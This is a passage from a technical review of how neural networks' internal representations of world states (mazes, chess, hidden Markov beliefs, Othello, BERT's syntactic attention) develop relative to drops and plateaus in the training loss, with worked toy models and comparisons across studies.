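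Loss and correctness can also diverge because different programs may have the same effect. Three right turns are equivalent to one left turn, but the loss penalises the network for choosing one when the reference program has the other. Over training, the network's programs became shorter on average than the reference programs, and more of them were correct. The loss on reference programs is therefore an imperfect measure of how well the network has learned what the instructions do.

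### Maze walls and a jump in generalisation

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) also followed a representation across checkpoints. Each training example lists a maze's open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives a start, a target and the shortest path between them. Unlike an Othello network, a maze network receives the whole world state in its input. It must gather the scattered connections into a form it can use to choose a path.

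They studied two models in detail. One has about 1.2 million parameters and was trained on corridors that never fork. The other has about 9.6 million and was trained on mazes with forks. At the last token before the path, they fitted four linear probes for each square, one for each possible wall.

In the larger model, these probes recovered the maze with more than 90% accuracy, and did best at the second of its twelve layers. A sensible baseline is well above 50%, because the outer walls are always present. For example, a 6×6 maze with exactly one route between any two squares has 35 open connections out of a possible 60, so a predictor that always guesses a wall on the outside and an opening on the inside is right about 65% of the time.

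The larger model's wall decodability and maze-solving performance improved most in the same periods. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representation contributes to the behaviour. They compare the change to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after it has learned its training examples.

Performance on new mazes can jump without a sudden drop in the training loss at the same time. The training loss can fall earlier, while performance on new examples stays poor, as in grokking. The share of perfect paths, like the share of correct programs, can also jump when the accuracy of each step rises only a little.

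The two models' losses also cover different tokens. The larger model trained only on predicting the path, while the smaller one trained on the whole text, including the randomly ordered list of connections. Much of the smaller model's loss is irreducible because that order is random, so a sudden improvement on the path would be hard to see in its aggregate loss.

The smaller model never developed a clear linear representation of the maze. On new corridors of the kind it trained on, it still predicted a randomly chosen path token correctly 93.0% of the time, but only 38.3% of its complete paths were exactly right. In a wider comparison, some models did well without a decodable maze, but the very best had one. A network's predictions can therefore improve considerably before a linear representation of the maze appears, or without one ever appearing.

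### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to look several moves ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tracked how the network's representation of chess changed over a million training steps.

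The board is in the input, so the researchers probed for concepts that a player would have to work out from it, such as whether the opponent's queen can be captured and how safe the king is. Many concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions. The researchers fitted new linear probes for each concept, layer and checkpoint, with a penalty that limited how many activations each probe could use.

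All the probes used the same positions from human games throughout, so a rise in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network. The Karel study lacked this safeguard. Probes fitted directly to the input gave a baseline for measuring what the network's own computation added.

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Its estimate of the result comes to depend on material, meaning the value of each side's pieces |
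| After 16,000 | Stockfish's overall evaluation starts to become much easier to decode |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts start to become easier to decode; king safety, threats and mobility start to influence the estimated result |
| 25,000–60,000 | It comes to prefer standard opening moves |
| 64,000 | Probes for Stockfish's evaluation exceed an R² of 0.75 after ten layers |
| 128,000 | Decodability of Stockfish's evaluation levels off; piece values settle near the conventional ones |

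Many of the probes were taken at successive doublings of the step count, so a date of "about 32,000" steps could be off by many thousands. The learning rate fell by a factor of ten at step 100,000, which may have caused the levelling-off at 128,000 steps, but it did not fall during the earlier rise. A second training run gave very similar results.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between successive checkpoints before seeing the probe results. He thought that the network improved mainly at judging material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and mainly at judging king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. The concepts came to influence the network's estimate of the result in roughly the same order.

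McGrath and colleagues compared the concepts with the network's play and its estimates of the result, not with a drop in the loss. A simple comparison with the training loss would also be hard to interpret, because the network learns from games it generates itself. For move choice, the loss is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the search's. The search improves as the network does, so the target changes during training. The networks that generate games update every 1,000 steps, and training uses only the latest million positions.

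The opening move shows how large this effect could be. White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained network spreads its probability evenly over them, with an entropy of 4.32 bits (3.00 nats). After a million steps, the entropy in three runs was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits (about 2 nats). If the entropy of the search's move distribution fell by a similar amount, the lowest possible loss on the first move would fall by about one nat, even if the network matched its target no better than before. The loss could also rise when a better search starts to put more weight on moves to which the network gives low probability.

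The timing of the rapid improvement also depends on the training setup. McGrath and colleagues say it would shift if the game-playing networks were updated more or less often. The random games that initially fill the store of positions cannot explain the delay, because training uses them up in under 250 steps. Researchers could compare concepts with loss in such a system by measuring each checkpoint's loss on a fixed set of positions with fixed target moves.

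### Belief states in hidden Markov processes

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens usually cannot be certain of the current state, so the best they can do is keep a belief state (a probability for each hidden state) and update it after every token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers trained on such tokens encode these belief states.

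Write the belief state as a row of probabilities η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix that gives, for every pair of states, the probability of moving from one to the other while emitting token x. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. The process usually emits the current state's own token and usually stays in that state. With the transition probabilities that Shai and colleagues used, the formula gives these values.

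| Tokens seen | Belief in states 1, 2 and 3 | Probability that A, B or C comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A | 0.85, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.67, 0.16, 0.16 |
| A, A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 |
| A, B | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 |

Every belief is a point in a triangle in which each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points reachable in Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear regression from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. At the end of training, the predicted points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting procedure.

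Shai and colleagues found that the fractal emerged gradually over training, and the regression error fell at each successive stage they reported. They also plotted the error against validation loss divided by the best possible loss, and lower loss went with lower error. This is consistent with both improving smoothly. But the plot leaves out time, so it does not show a break point for either, and they did not measure a lag between the two.

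In Mess3, some link between loss and decodability is almost guaranteed, because the exact belief can be calculated from the correct next-token probabilities. The probability that A comes next is 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1), and the same formula holds for B and state 2 and for C and state 3. The loss therefore cannot reach its minimum until the beliefs can be recovered from the network, though not necessarily linearly. The beliefs could still form in an earlier layer before the network uses them to predict.

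Their other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and repeats this pattern. An observer who does not yet know where the pattern starts can hold different beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The regression succeeded only when it used all the layers together. Here, too, its error fell as the loss fell. This result is more informative than the Mess3 result because the probabilities for the next bit do not by themselves determine the belief.

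*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) plots loss and decodability over the same training run, using data from five independent hidden processes running at once. The loss, the regression error for each process, and the number of dimensions that account for 95% of the variation in the activations all fall during training, and the regression error is correlated with the loss. After an early phase, the overall shape of the representation has settled and the number of dimensions hardly changes, but the loss and the regression error keep falling slowly for a long time as the details improve.

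The number of dimensions also shows how the network represents the five processes. When the processes depend on one another in a chain, tracking every joint combination of states would require 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would require only 10. The trained network's activations settle at 10 dimensions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two agents that respond to each other. It refits linear probes at several checkpoints and finds that a separate representation of each agent's beliefs emerges during training, but the comparison across checkpoints does not include the loss.

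### Tracking a shuffled order

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, gave language models a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained them to give the order of the objects after each one. Unlike the networks above, these models were trained directly on the world state, so a lower loss is by definition a better prediction of the state. This setup can show which parts of the state a network learns first, but not whether a hidden representation forms before the loss drops.

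The trained networks used one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into longer and longer blocks, and their predictions of the full order and its parity (whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce that order) improved together. Others first learned parity across the whole sequence, then learned the full order. The training loss followed a different pattern with each method, and networks that learned parity and order together tended to reach a lower loss sooner.

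A loss plateau could indicate that a network has learned only part of the state. For example, three objects have six possible orders, so a uniform guess has a loss of 1.79 nats. Parity rules out half of them and lowers the loss to 1.10 nats. With five objects, the two losses are 4.79 and 4.09 nats. A network that had learned only parity would stay at the lower loss until it learned more about the order.

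The method could differ between runs that varied only in the order of the training data, so averaging over runs would blur the two patterns. A linear probe for parity could also be misleading about when a network learned parity. After training, the probe could read parity from early layers in networks that had learned parity first. In the other networks, it succeeded only at the last layer or at none, although their outputs had the correct parity. A researcher who relied on the probe would conclude that these networks learned parity very late or never.

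### The gap in the Othello evidence

Othello would suit a direct test of the timing, but the best-known studies have probed only fully trained networks. Hazineh and colleagues plotted the training loss and regularly counted legal moves on 500 test games, but they fitted their board probes to the trained models. Their results therefore compare layers and model sizes, but not stages of training.

After training an Othello network, Rofin and colleagues found the probe directions for each square and repeated the run with the same random seed and data. At every step of the repeat, they calculated how far each part of the training signal moved the activations towards their final values along those directions. They added up these contributions over the whole run, so the totals show where the signal came from but not when it acted.

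For a small language model trained on children's stories, the contributions to one feature, a token's position in the story, were plotted over time. Partway through training, signals from later tokens began to shape this feature. A similar plot for Othello squares, set beside the loss, would help show when the board representation formed. But it would use probe directions from the end of training, so it could miss an earlier representation that used other directions.

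Any such study would also need to compare its probe results at each checkpoint with Garg's Othello baseline. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a record of who placed each disc for a representation of the board itself.

### How the studies compare

Neither Ivanitskiy and colleagues nor McGrath and colleagues tested whether the representations they studied formed at the same time as a loss drop. Jin and Rinard plotted both decodability and loss, but their statistical test related decodability to the generation of correct programs rather than to loss. Shai and colleagues and *Transformers learn factored representations* related decodability to loss but didn't measure the lag between break points in the two curves.

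| Study | Measurements during training | Decodability | Loss | Closest timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | Every 4,000 of 76,000 steps | Unreliable in the first half, lowest in the third quarter, then rises | On program tokens, flat and then falling from halfway | After the loss drop begins |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Several checkpoints of two models | Rises in one model, alongside its performance on new mazes | Not compared | Unknown |
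| McGrath and colleagues | Checkpoints across 1,000,000 steps | Many concepts start to rise at about 32,000 steps | Not compared; the training target also changes | Unknown |
| Shai and colleagues | Several stages of training | Improves gradually | Lower when decodability is higher | Gradual improvement in both |
| *Transformers learn factored representations* | Throughout training | Improves steadily | Falls steadily | Gradual improvement in both |
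| Li, Guo and Andreas | Accuracy of the network's own outputs | Parity first in some runs, parity and order together in others | Measures the state directly | Simultaneous by design |

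## How a representation can form while the loss is flat

In the network trained on Karel programs, the robot's state became clearly decodable only after the loss on program tokens had started to fall. A representation can also form earlier, while the loss is flat, as even a network with two weights can show.

### A network with two weights

The network receives a number x, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across the training data, and must output the same number. It computes a hidden value h = ax and then the prediction bh. Here x stands for the world state, h for the network's representation of it, and b for everything between the representation and the prediction. With half the average squared error as the loss,

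L = ½(1 − ab)²

The loss is zero when ab = 1. Both weights start at 0.01, so ab starts at 0.0001 and the loss at almost exactly ½.

Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The rate for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. Early in training both weights are tiny, so both change slowly, and this produces the plateau. To follow the prediction as a whole, let s = ab. The product rule gives ds/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − s). The weights start equal and obey matching equations, so they stay equal. Then a² and b² both equal s, and

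ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for linear networks with one hidden layer. With the starting values above, its solution is s = 1/(1 + 9,999e^(−2t)), an S-shaped curve. During the plateau, s grows about 7.4-fold per unit of time but is still so close to zero that the loss barely changes.

Now suppose a probe tries to recover x from h, and its reading contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise stands for the other activity in the same layer. The best linear probe then has

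R² = a²/(a² + 0.01)

| Time | Hidden weight a | Probe R² | Loss | Fall in loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.07 | 0.499 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.35 | 0.495 | 1% |
| 2.31 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.490 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.80 | 0.462 | 8% |
| 4.16 | 0.541 | 0.97 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.99 | 0.049 | 90% |

The probe's R² reaches 0.5 at about t = 2.3, when the loss has fallen by only 2%. The loss halves at about t = 4.2, and by then R² is 0.97.

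The probe can recover a weak signal before the network's output can use it, because the probe can rescale the signal. At t = 2.3 the best probe multiplies h by 5, while the network multiplies h by its output weight b, which is 0.1. Researchers fit the probe to completion at each checkpoint, but the network has to increase b by gradient descent, and b grows slowly while a is small.

How far the probe is ahead of the loss depends on the noise. With no noise, R² would be 1 before any training, because h is an exact multiple of x. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, R² reaches 0.5 at about t = 3.4, when the loss has already fallen by 17%. With a standard deviation of 1, R² never gets above 0.5. The measured time at which a representation forms therefore depends partly on the probe and the rest of the layer.

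A longer plateau does not mean a longer lag between the rise in R² and the fall in loss. If both weights start ten times smaller, both changes come about 2.3 time units later, and the lag stays at about 1.9.

Saxe and colleagues found that when a network learns several independent features, each follows its own S-shaped curve and takes a time roughly inversely proportional to its correlation with the output. Suppose a second feature is half as strongly correlated with the output as the first. At t = 6, the network has almost finished learning the first feature, and its output uses the second at only 7% of full strength. But the same noisy probe would already recover the second feature with an R² of 0.79. A nonlinear network they trained on the same task had similar curves, though they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task.

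### Attention that improves before the loss drops

Transformers are harder to analyse, but researchers can measure individual parts of them during a plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a "moving-window sum". The network reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, followed by a separator, and must then write 16 more numbers. The first is a copy of the first input, and the rest are the sums of each neighbouring pair of inputs, modulo 17. For example, if the inputs begin 5, 14, 3, the outputs begin 5, 2, 0.

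Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise. The loss stalled and then fell suddenly. During the plateau the network already had a partial solution, which copied the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong. Partial solutions also appeared in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1.

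To compute a sum, the network has to attend to the right pair of inputs. Gopalani and Hu therefore tracked the share of total attention, in absolute value, that falls on the positions each output needs. This "attention progress measure" rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely changed, but the measure rose noticeably.

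The network's activations also changed during the plateau. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. The average cosine similarity between the activations at different output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95. Both measures started to fall while the loss was still flat. The activations could still have contained information about the sums despite being so similar, since a probe could subtract the part they share and enlarge what remains.

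Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. In some runs they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant. In others they froze parts of the network at their final values from a normal run and trained the rest from scratch. The query and key weights determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights determine what information it passes on.

| Change to training | Plateau | Similarity between output positions |
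|---|---|---|
| None | Long | Peaks near 0.95 |
| Correct attention multiplied by 10 from the start | Shorter | Peaks near 0.6, briefly |
| Correct attention multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5 | Longer | Stays high for longer |
| Final embeddings, query and key weights | No significant plateau | Rises to about 0.45 |
| The same, plus final value and output weights | No significant plateau | Rises to about 0.15 |
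| Final embeddings alone, or final feed-forward weights | Long | Still high |

Supplying finished versions of the other parts did not remove the plateau, which is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck. The main experiments used linear attention to rule out a known cause of slow learning in the usual softmax attention, but softmax attention gave similar results.

The attention measure shows where the network gets its information, not when the sums became decodable. A network could attend to the right pair for some time before it could add them. The equivalent for a board game would be learning which earlier moves matter before representing the board.

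Token activations also became similar to one another early in the training of larger language models. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The average similarity between the final-layer activations of generated tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and about 0.43 at step 600. These checks confirm the early repetition and similarity, but they do not measure attention progress, because nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text.

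### Finding the right directions before using them

The two-weight network has only one feature to enlarge. A larger network must also learn which combinations of its inputs matter, and it can do this while its weights are still too small to affect the loss.

A network's tangent kernel can align with the correct labels before the loss falls, which Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) called the "silent alignment effect" in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. When the three researchers trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the kernel had aligned with the labels by about t = 50, but the loss did not start to fall until about t = 300. The effect was clearest when they first rescaled the images so that all directions in the data had equal variance. Without that step, the kernel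 kept changing direction while the loss fell.

Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, published in September 2026, proves a stronger version for networks with one hidden layer. The target is a function of only a few directions in the input, called the teacher subspace. It might depend on 2 of 16 inputs, for example, and the network does not know which. To find the directions that the network relies on, Kumar uses the average gradient outer product,

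G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

where ∇f(x) is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. The main eigenvectors of G are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. If the whole output shrinks by a factor of 100, G shrinks too but its eigenvectors stay the same. The measure can therefore detect a correct direction even when the output is tiny, much as a probe can detect a weak signal.

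Kumar scores the alignment by the worst-recovered direction of the teacher subspace, so a network cannot score well by finding only the easiest one. But G depends on both the current output weights and the hidden features, so better alignment does not show that the features have improved. To test the features themselves, Kumar freezes them, rescales each one to a standard size, and fits new output weights at every checkpoint, with the same limits on their size. The limits are needed because a probe with unlimited weights can amplify an arbitrarily weak signal, as the two-weight network shows.

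The theorem applies to networks that start with small random weights and are trained on a family of targets built from cubic-like functions. With high probability, the alignment score rises by at least 0.5 and the error of the refitted output falls by more than 0.399 while the loss stays close to its starting value of 1. Later in the same run, the network's own loss falls below every value it had on the plateau.

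The accompanying simulations test 21 targets from 50 starting points each, including many targets that the theorem doesn't cover. For one target, the product of one input and a smooth function of another, the average alignment rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, and the average refitted error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss stayed near 1. The refitted error started below 1 because random features are somewhat useful even before training, so the relevant gain is the drop from 0.829.

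Individual hidden units often responded to a mixture of the relevant inputs, even after the network had recovered the right subspace. A researcher looking for one unit per feature could therefore miss the representation.

The proof assumes bell-shaped (Gaussian) inputs and exact averages over all possible data, and it may need extremely wide networks and extremely small starting weights. It shows that features can become much more useful during a plateau, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. A second theorem covers SwiGLU layers, which multiply one signal by a smooth gate. It applies to more kinds of target, but it proves only that the network's most influential direction lies close to the teacher subspace, not that the loss later falls.

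### Switching a plateau on and off

Such plateaus can come from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, as well as from small starting weights. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, September 2026) studies plateaus caused by the optimiser.

Under ordinary gradient descent, steps shrink as the gradient shrinks. The optimiser Muon, in its exact form, replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient matrix with 1, so the length of a step does not depend on the size of the gradient. Near a minimum, the weights therefore overshoot. If the error in one weight is z and its loss is μz², steps of length η can leave the error alternating between +η/2 and −η/2. The loss then stays at μη²/4, although ordinary gradient descent would bring it to zero.

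Other errors can keep shrinking while the loss stays near this floor. With η = 0.3, an error of size 1 along a direction in which the inputs hardly vary can add less than 5% to the loss. Such an error takes at least 443 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). The network can therefore correct a large mistake about the target over thousands of steps while the loss barely changes.

Kumar observed this pattern in 33 settings with different targets. The loss alternated between two levels, and in the clearest cases its average over pairs of steps stayed flat or rose while the network's main directions turned towards the teacher subspace. In six of the cleanest settings, the network's loss was about 5 to 11 times the loss with refitted output weights. The refit also removed parts of the hidden weights, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to poor output weights.

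In deeper networks, Kumar controlled the plateau by freezing layers. The first layer always trained with exact Muon steps, while the later layers were either trained or frozen. With the later layers frozen, the average loss stayed within 5% in almost all runs, at depths from 4 to 24 layers. Over the same period, the alignment of the worst-recovered direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53. Freezing the later layers at step 500 started the plateau, and unfreezing them at that step ended it.

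The two-weight network behaves similarly if b stays fixed at 0.01. The hidden weight a still grows by about 0.01 per unit of time. The noisy probe's R² reaches 0.9 at about t = 29, when the loss has fallen by only 0.6%. The loss doesn't halve until about t = 3,500. In this case, forming the representation and lowering the loss depend on different weights.

However, the differences in loss in the freezing experiments were modest. In eight-layer networks, training the later layers with smaller steps lowered the loss by 8% to 14%. With full-size steps the median fall was 4.7%, within the 5% range that counted as flat. The result also depends on the optimiser. When the first layer used ordinary gradient descent or Adam, the standard choice for transformers, the loss fell instead of staying flat. In the deep networks, momentum and the approximation that Muon uses in practice also disrupted the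 pattern of features improving during a flat loss. These experiments show that features can improve while the loss stays flat, but they are weak evidence about a typical language model.

### Earlier evidence from parities and grokking

The idea of hidden progress is older than these experiments. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to report whether a few chosen bits in a long random string contain an even or odd number of ones. Finding only some of the chosen bits doesn't improve the network's predictions, so the loss stays flat for a long time before it drops.

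Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is, on average, slightly different for the bits that determine the label, so training gradually strengthens the weights on those bits. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew during the plateau, in a way that distinguished these runs from runs on random labels. There is also evidence against the explanation that the network searches at random until it finds the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and in a million trials none did.

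The best-known example comes from grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of all additions modulo 113. The finished network represented numbers as positions on circles, using waves of five frequencies. The researchers then measured how well each earlier checkpoint did with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them.

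For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised examples and did not use these frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 it relied on them more and more, although training and test loss were flat. Test loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised solution.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Like Rofin and colleagues' probe directions, these measures could miss an earlier representation that differs from the final one.

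A fitted readout avoids part of this problem because it does not need the final network's weights. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 in 20 runs. Before starting the runs, they chose to study updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout this period, the networks classified every training example correctly and their training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new examples rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. At each checkpoint, they fitted a new output layer, the readout, to the training examples. The readout reached 90% accuracy on new examples at update 6,500 in every run, whereas the networks themselves reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

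The network had perfect training accuracy on this plateau, although its training loss was about 1.5 nats. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct answer, which can easily be the highest probability among 31 possible answers. So the loss can stay level while the network's features, and its answers to new questions, keep changing.

In transformers trained on larger versions of the task, however, a comparable fitted readout reached 50% accuracy later than the network did in all 30 runs, by a median of 500 to 1,200 updates. Poor accuracy from a fitted readout therefore does not prove that the network lacks the information, because the network may have learned a better way to use it than the fitting method produces.

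Grokking is also an imperfect model for the formation of world states, because in grokking, accuracy on new examples measures progress that the training loss does not. Networks that see new data at every step, such as those of Gopalani and Hu, have nearly the same training and test losses, so any hidden progress must be inside the network.

### Plateaus without hidden progress

During some plateaus, no representation is forming. If both weights in the two-weight network start at exactly zero, both rates of change are zero, and the network never learns. Real networks start with random weights, so some growth usually begins at once. The practical test is whether a probe recovers more from the network during the plateau than the same probe would from an untrained network.

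Reddy and colleagues' stalled networks fail this test, and the evidence from the Karel plateau is inconclusive. In three of Kumar's Muon settings, each with at least 16 relevant directions, the network kept changing throughout training but never recovered all of them. The alignment of the worst-recovered direction was still below 0.2 at the end.

A single plateau can also contain both kinds of period. In the grokking run, the test loss was high for the first 9,400 epochs, but the final mechanism played no part in the first 1,400. The test loss did not show when that mechanism began to form. Partial solutions create a similar difficulty. A network that has learned to copy the first number in a moving-window sum has made progress, but this is not evidence that it has started to learn the sums. To detect whether it has, a measurement must target the part of the world state that the network still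 gets wrong.

The way researchers score the probe can also create apparent hidden progress. Billa compared the accuracy of linear probes on single tokens with the network's accuracy on whole answers, at the last checkpoint before the network passed 50%. These are the smallest network's results on two tasks.

| Task | Probe, per token | Whole answers expected at that rate | Whole answers the network got right |
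|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five tokens | 81% | 35% | 0% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 75% | 42% to 56% | 43% |

The third column assumes independent errors, and its range for addition covers three-digit and two-digit answers. On copying, the probe was well ahead of the network. On addition, the difference between 75% and 43% could come entirely from scoring single tokens in one case and whole answers in the other.

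A stronger test would combine a probe with retraining. Researchers could take an Othello network from the middle of a plateau, freeze its early layers, and train new later layers. They would repeat this with an untrained network and with one from the start of the plateau. If the board representation had formed during the plateau, the loss should fall sooner with the mid-plateau layers than with either of the others. If all three took equally long, the early layers probably made no progress during the plateau that later layers could use. The comparison with untrained layers is essential because the new later layers might learn to compute the board themselves.

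## Visible loss drops: syntactic attention and induction heads

Researchers have traced two loss drops in language models to particular structures. One is a set of attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words. The other is the induction head, which lets a model continue a passage it has already seen. Neither structure encodes a world state, but researchers have blocked both during training or supplied parts of them from the start. These experiments are much stronger evidence that the structures cause the drops than the matching curves available for programs, mazes and games.

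### Attention to grammar in BERT

BERT is trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens in a passage from the words on both sides, and grammar helps with this. A dependency parse describes a sentence's grammar by attaching each word to the word it modifies, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" attaches to "nests" and "nests" attaches to "builds".

Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in one such relation. One head may link adjectives to their nouns, and another objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose parent the heads identify correctly, using *Wall Street Journal* articles. A head's guess for a word's parent is the other word that shares the largest attention weight with it, in either direction. For each grammatical relation,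 they use only the head that guesses best.

Computing the UAS requires no trained probe, so the score can't come from grammar that a probe learned itself. But the procedure picks the best of the network's 144 heads for each syntactic relation, then uses each word's known relation to choose which head to read. Even an untrained network would get some parents right this way, so a sudden rise in the UAS is more informative than its level.

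The researchers tested BERT's grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". For each sentence, they hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT is correct if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, so guessing scores 50%.

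### Two onsets within one loss drop

In three training runs with different seeds, BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The UAS spiked at the start of this drop, called the structure onset, then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. BLiMP accuracy began to rise more steeply later in the same drop, at the capabilities onset. Chen and colleagues dated both onsets with their break-point formula. The learning rate had finished its initial rise by step 10,000, so a change in the schedule cannot explain them.

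GLUE is a set of language tasks that BERT performs after a short period of extra training on each one. Most GLUE scores jumped at the structure onset, along with the UAS and before the jump in BLiMP. BLiMP involves no extra training, so this fits a network that learned useful features before it fully used them in its own predictions.

The network's activations also changed between the two onsets. The researchers estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. The estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second distance is typically twice the first in one dimension but only 7% larger in ten, because in ten dimensions there is much more space slightly further out.

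The intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, steeply so just before the structure onset, but it rose between the two onsets. The squared size of the loss gradient, another measure of complexity, also rose sharply. The researchers interpret this as a period when BERT rapidly takes in new information. The dimension estimate uses only one vector per text and can't show what the extra dimensions encode, but it does show that the network was still reorganising after its attention to grammar had settled.

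Three runs alone would be weak evidence that the structure onset comes before the capabilities onset. Five public BERT runs showed similar curves, but their checkpoints were too far apart to reveal the order. More convincingly, when the researchers moved the structure onset earlier or later, the capabilities onset still came after it.

### Rewarding and suppressing syntactic attention

To move the onset, they added a term to the loss:

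L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head places from the first word to the second, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs, and the reported loss excludes the added term.

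| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Networks with permanent suppression had neither a clear structure onset nor a clear capabilities onset. They still scored above chance on BLiMP, so they learned some grammar, but they did not show the sudden gain. Matching curves alone could not have established that the gain depends on the structure.

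Suppression may have removed more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, and the suppressed networks attended less to nearby words in general. Part of the fall in BLiMP scores could therefore come from losing local information of every kind.

Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training lowered the loss early on but raised it by about 0.6 nats later, with no clear gain on BLiMP. This helps explain why the UAS does not correlate with grammatical ability across finished BERT models. In the rewarded runs, BLiMP accuracy began its sharp rise before the UAS had finished rising, which suggests that grammatical ability requires a certain amount of syntactic attention and that more makes little difference. If all the finished models have enough, comparing seeds cannot show whether grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. Suppressing syntactic attention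 can show this because it pushes the UAS well below its usual range.

Suppression also produced a different loss drop at about 6,000 steps, long before the normal structure onset. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that relies on distant context. When they masked a word in extracts of different lengths, predictions from long extracts improved before those from shorter ones. The suppressed networks' attention also depended less on the distance between words. Since the same architecture and data can produce an early loss drop with a different cause, the timing of a drop is not enough to identify the structure behind it.

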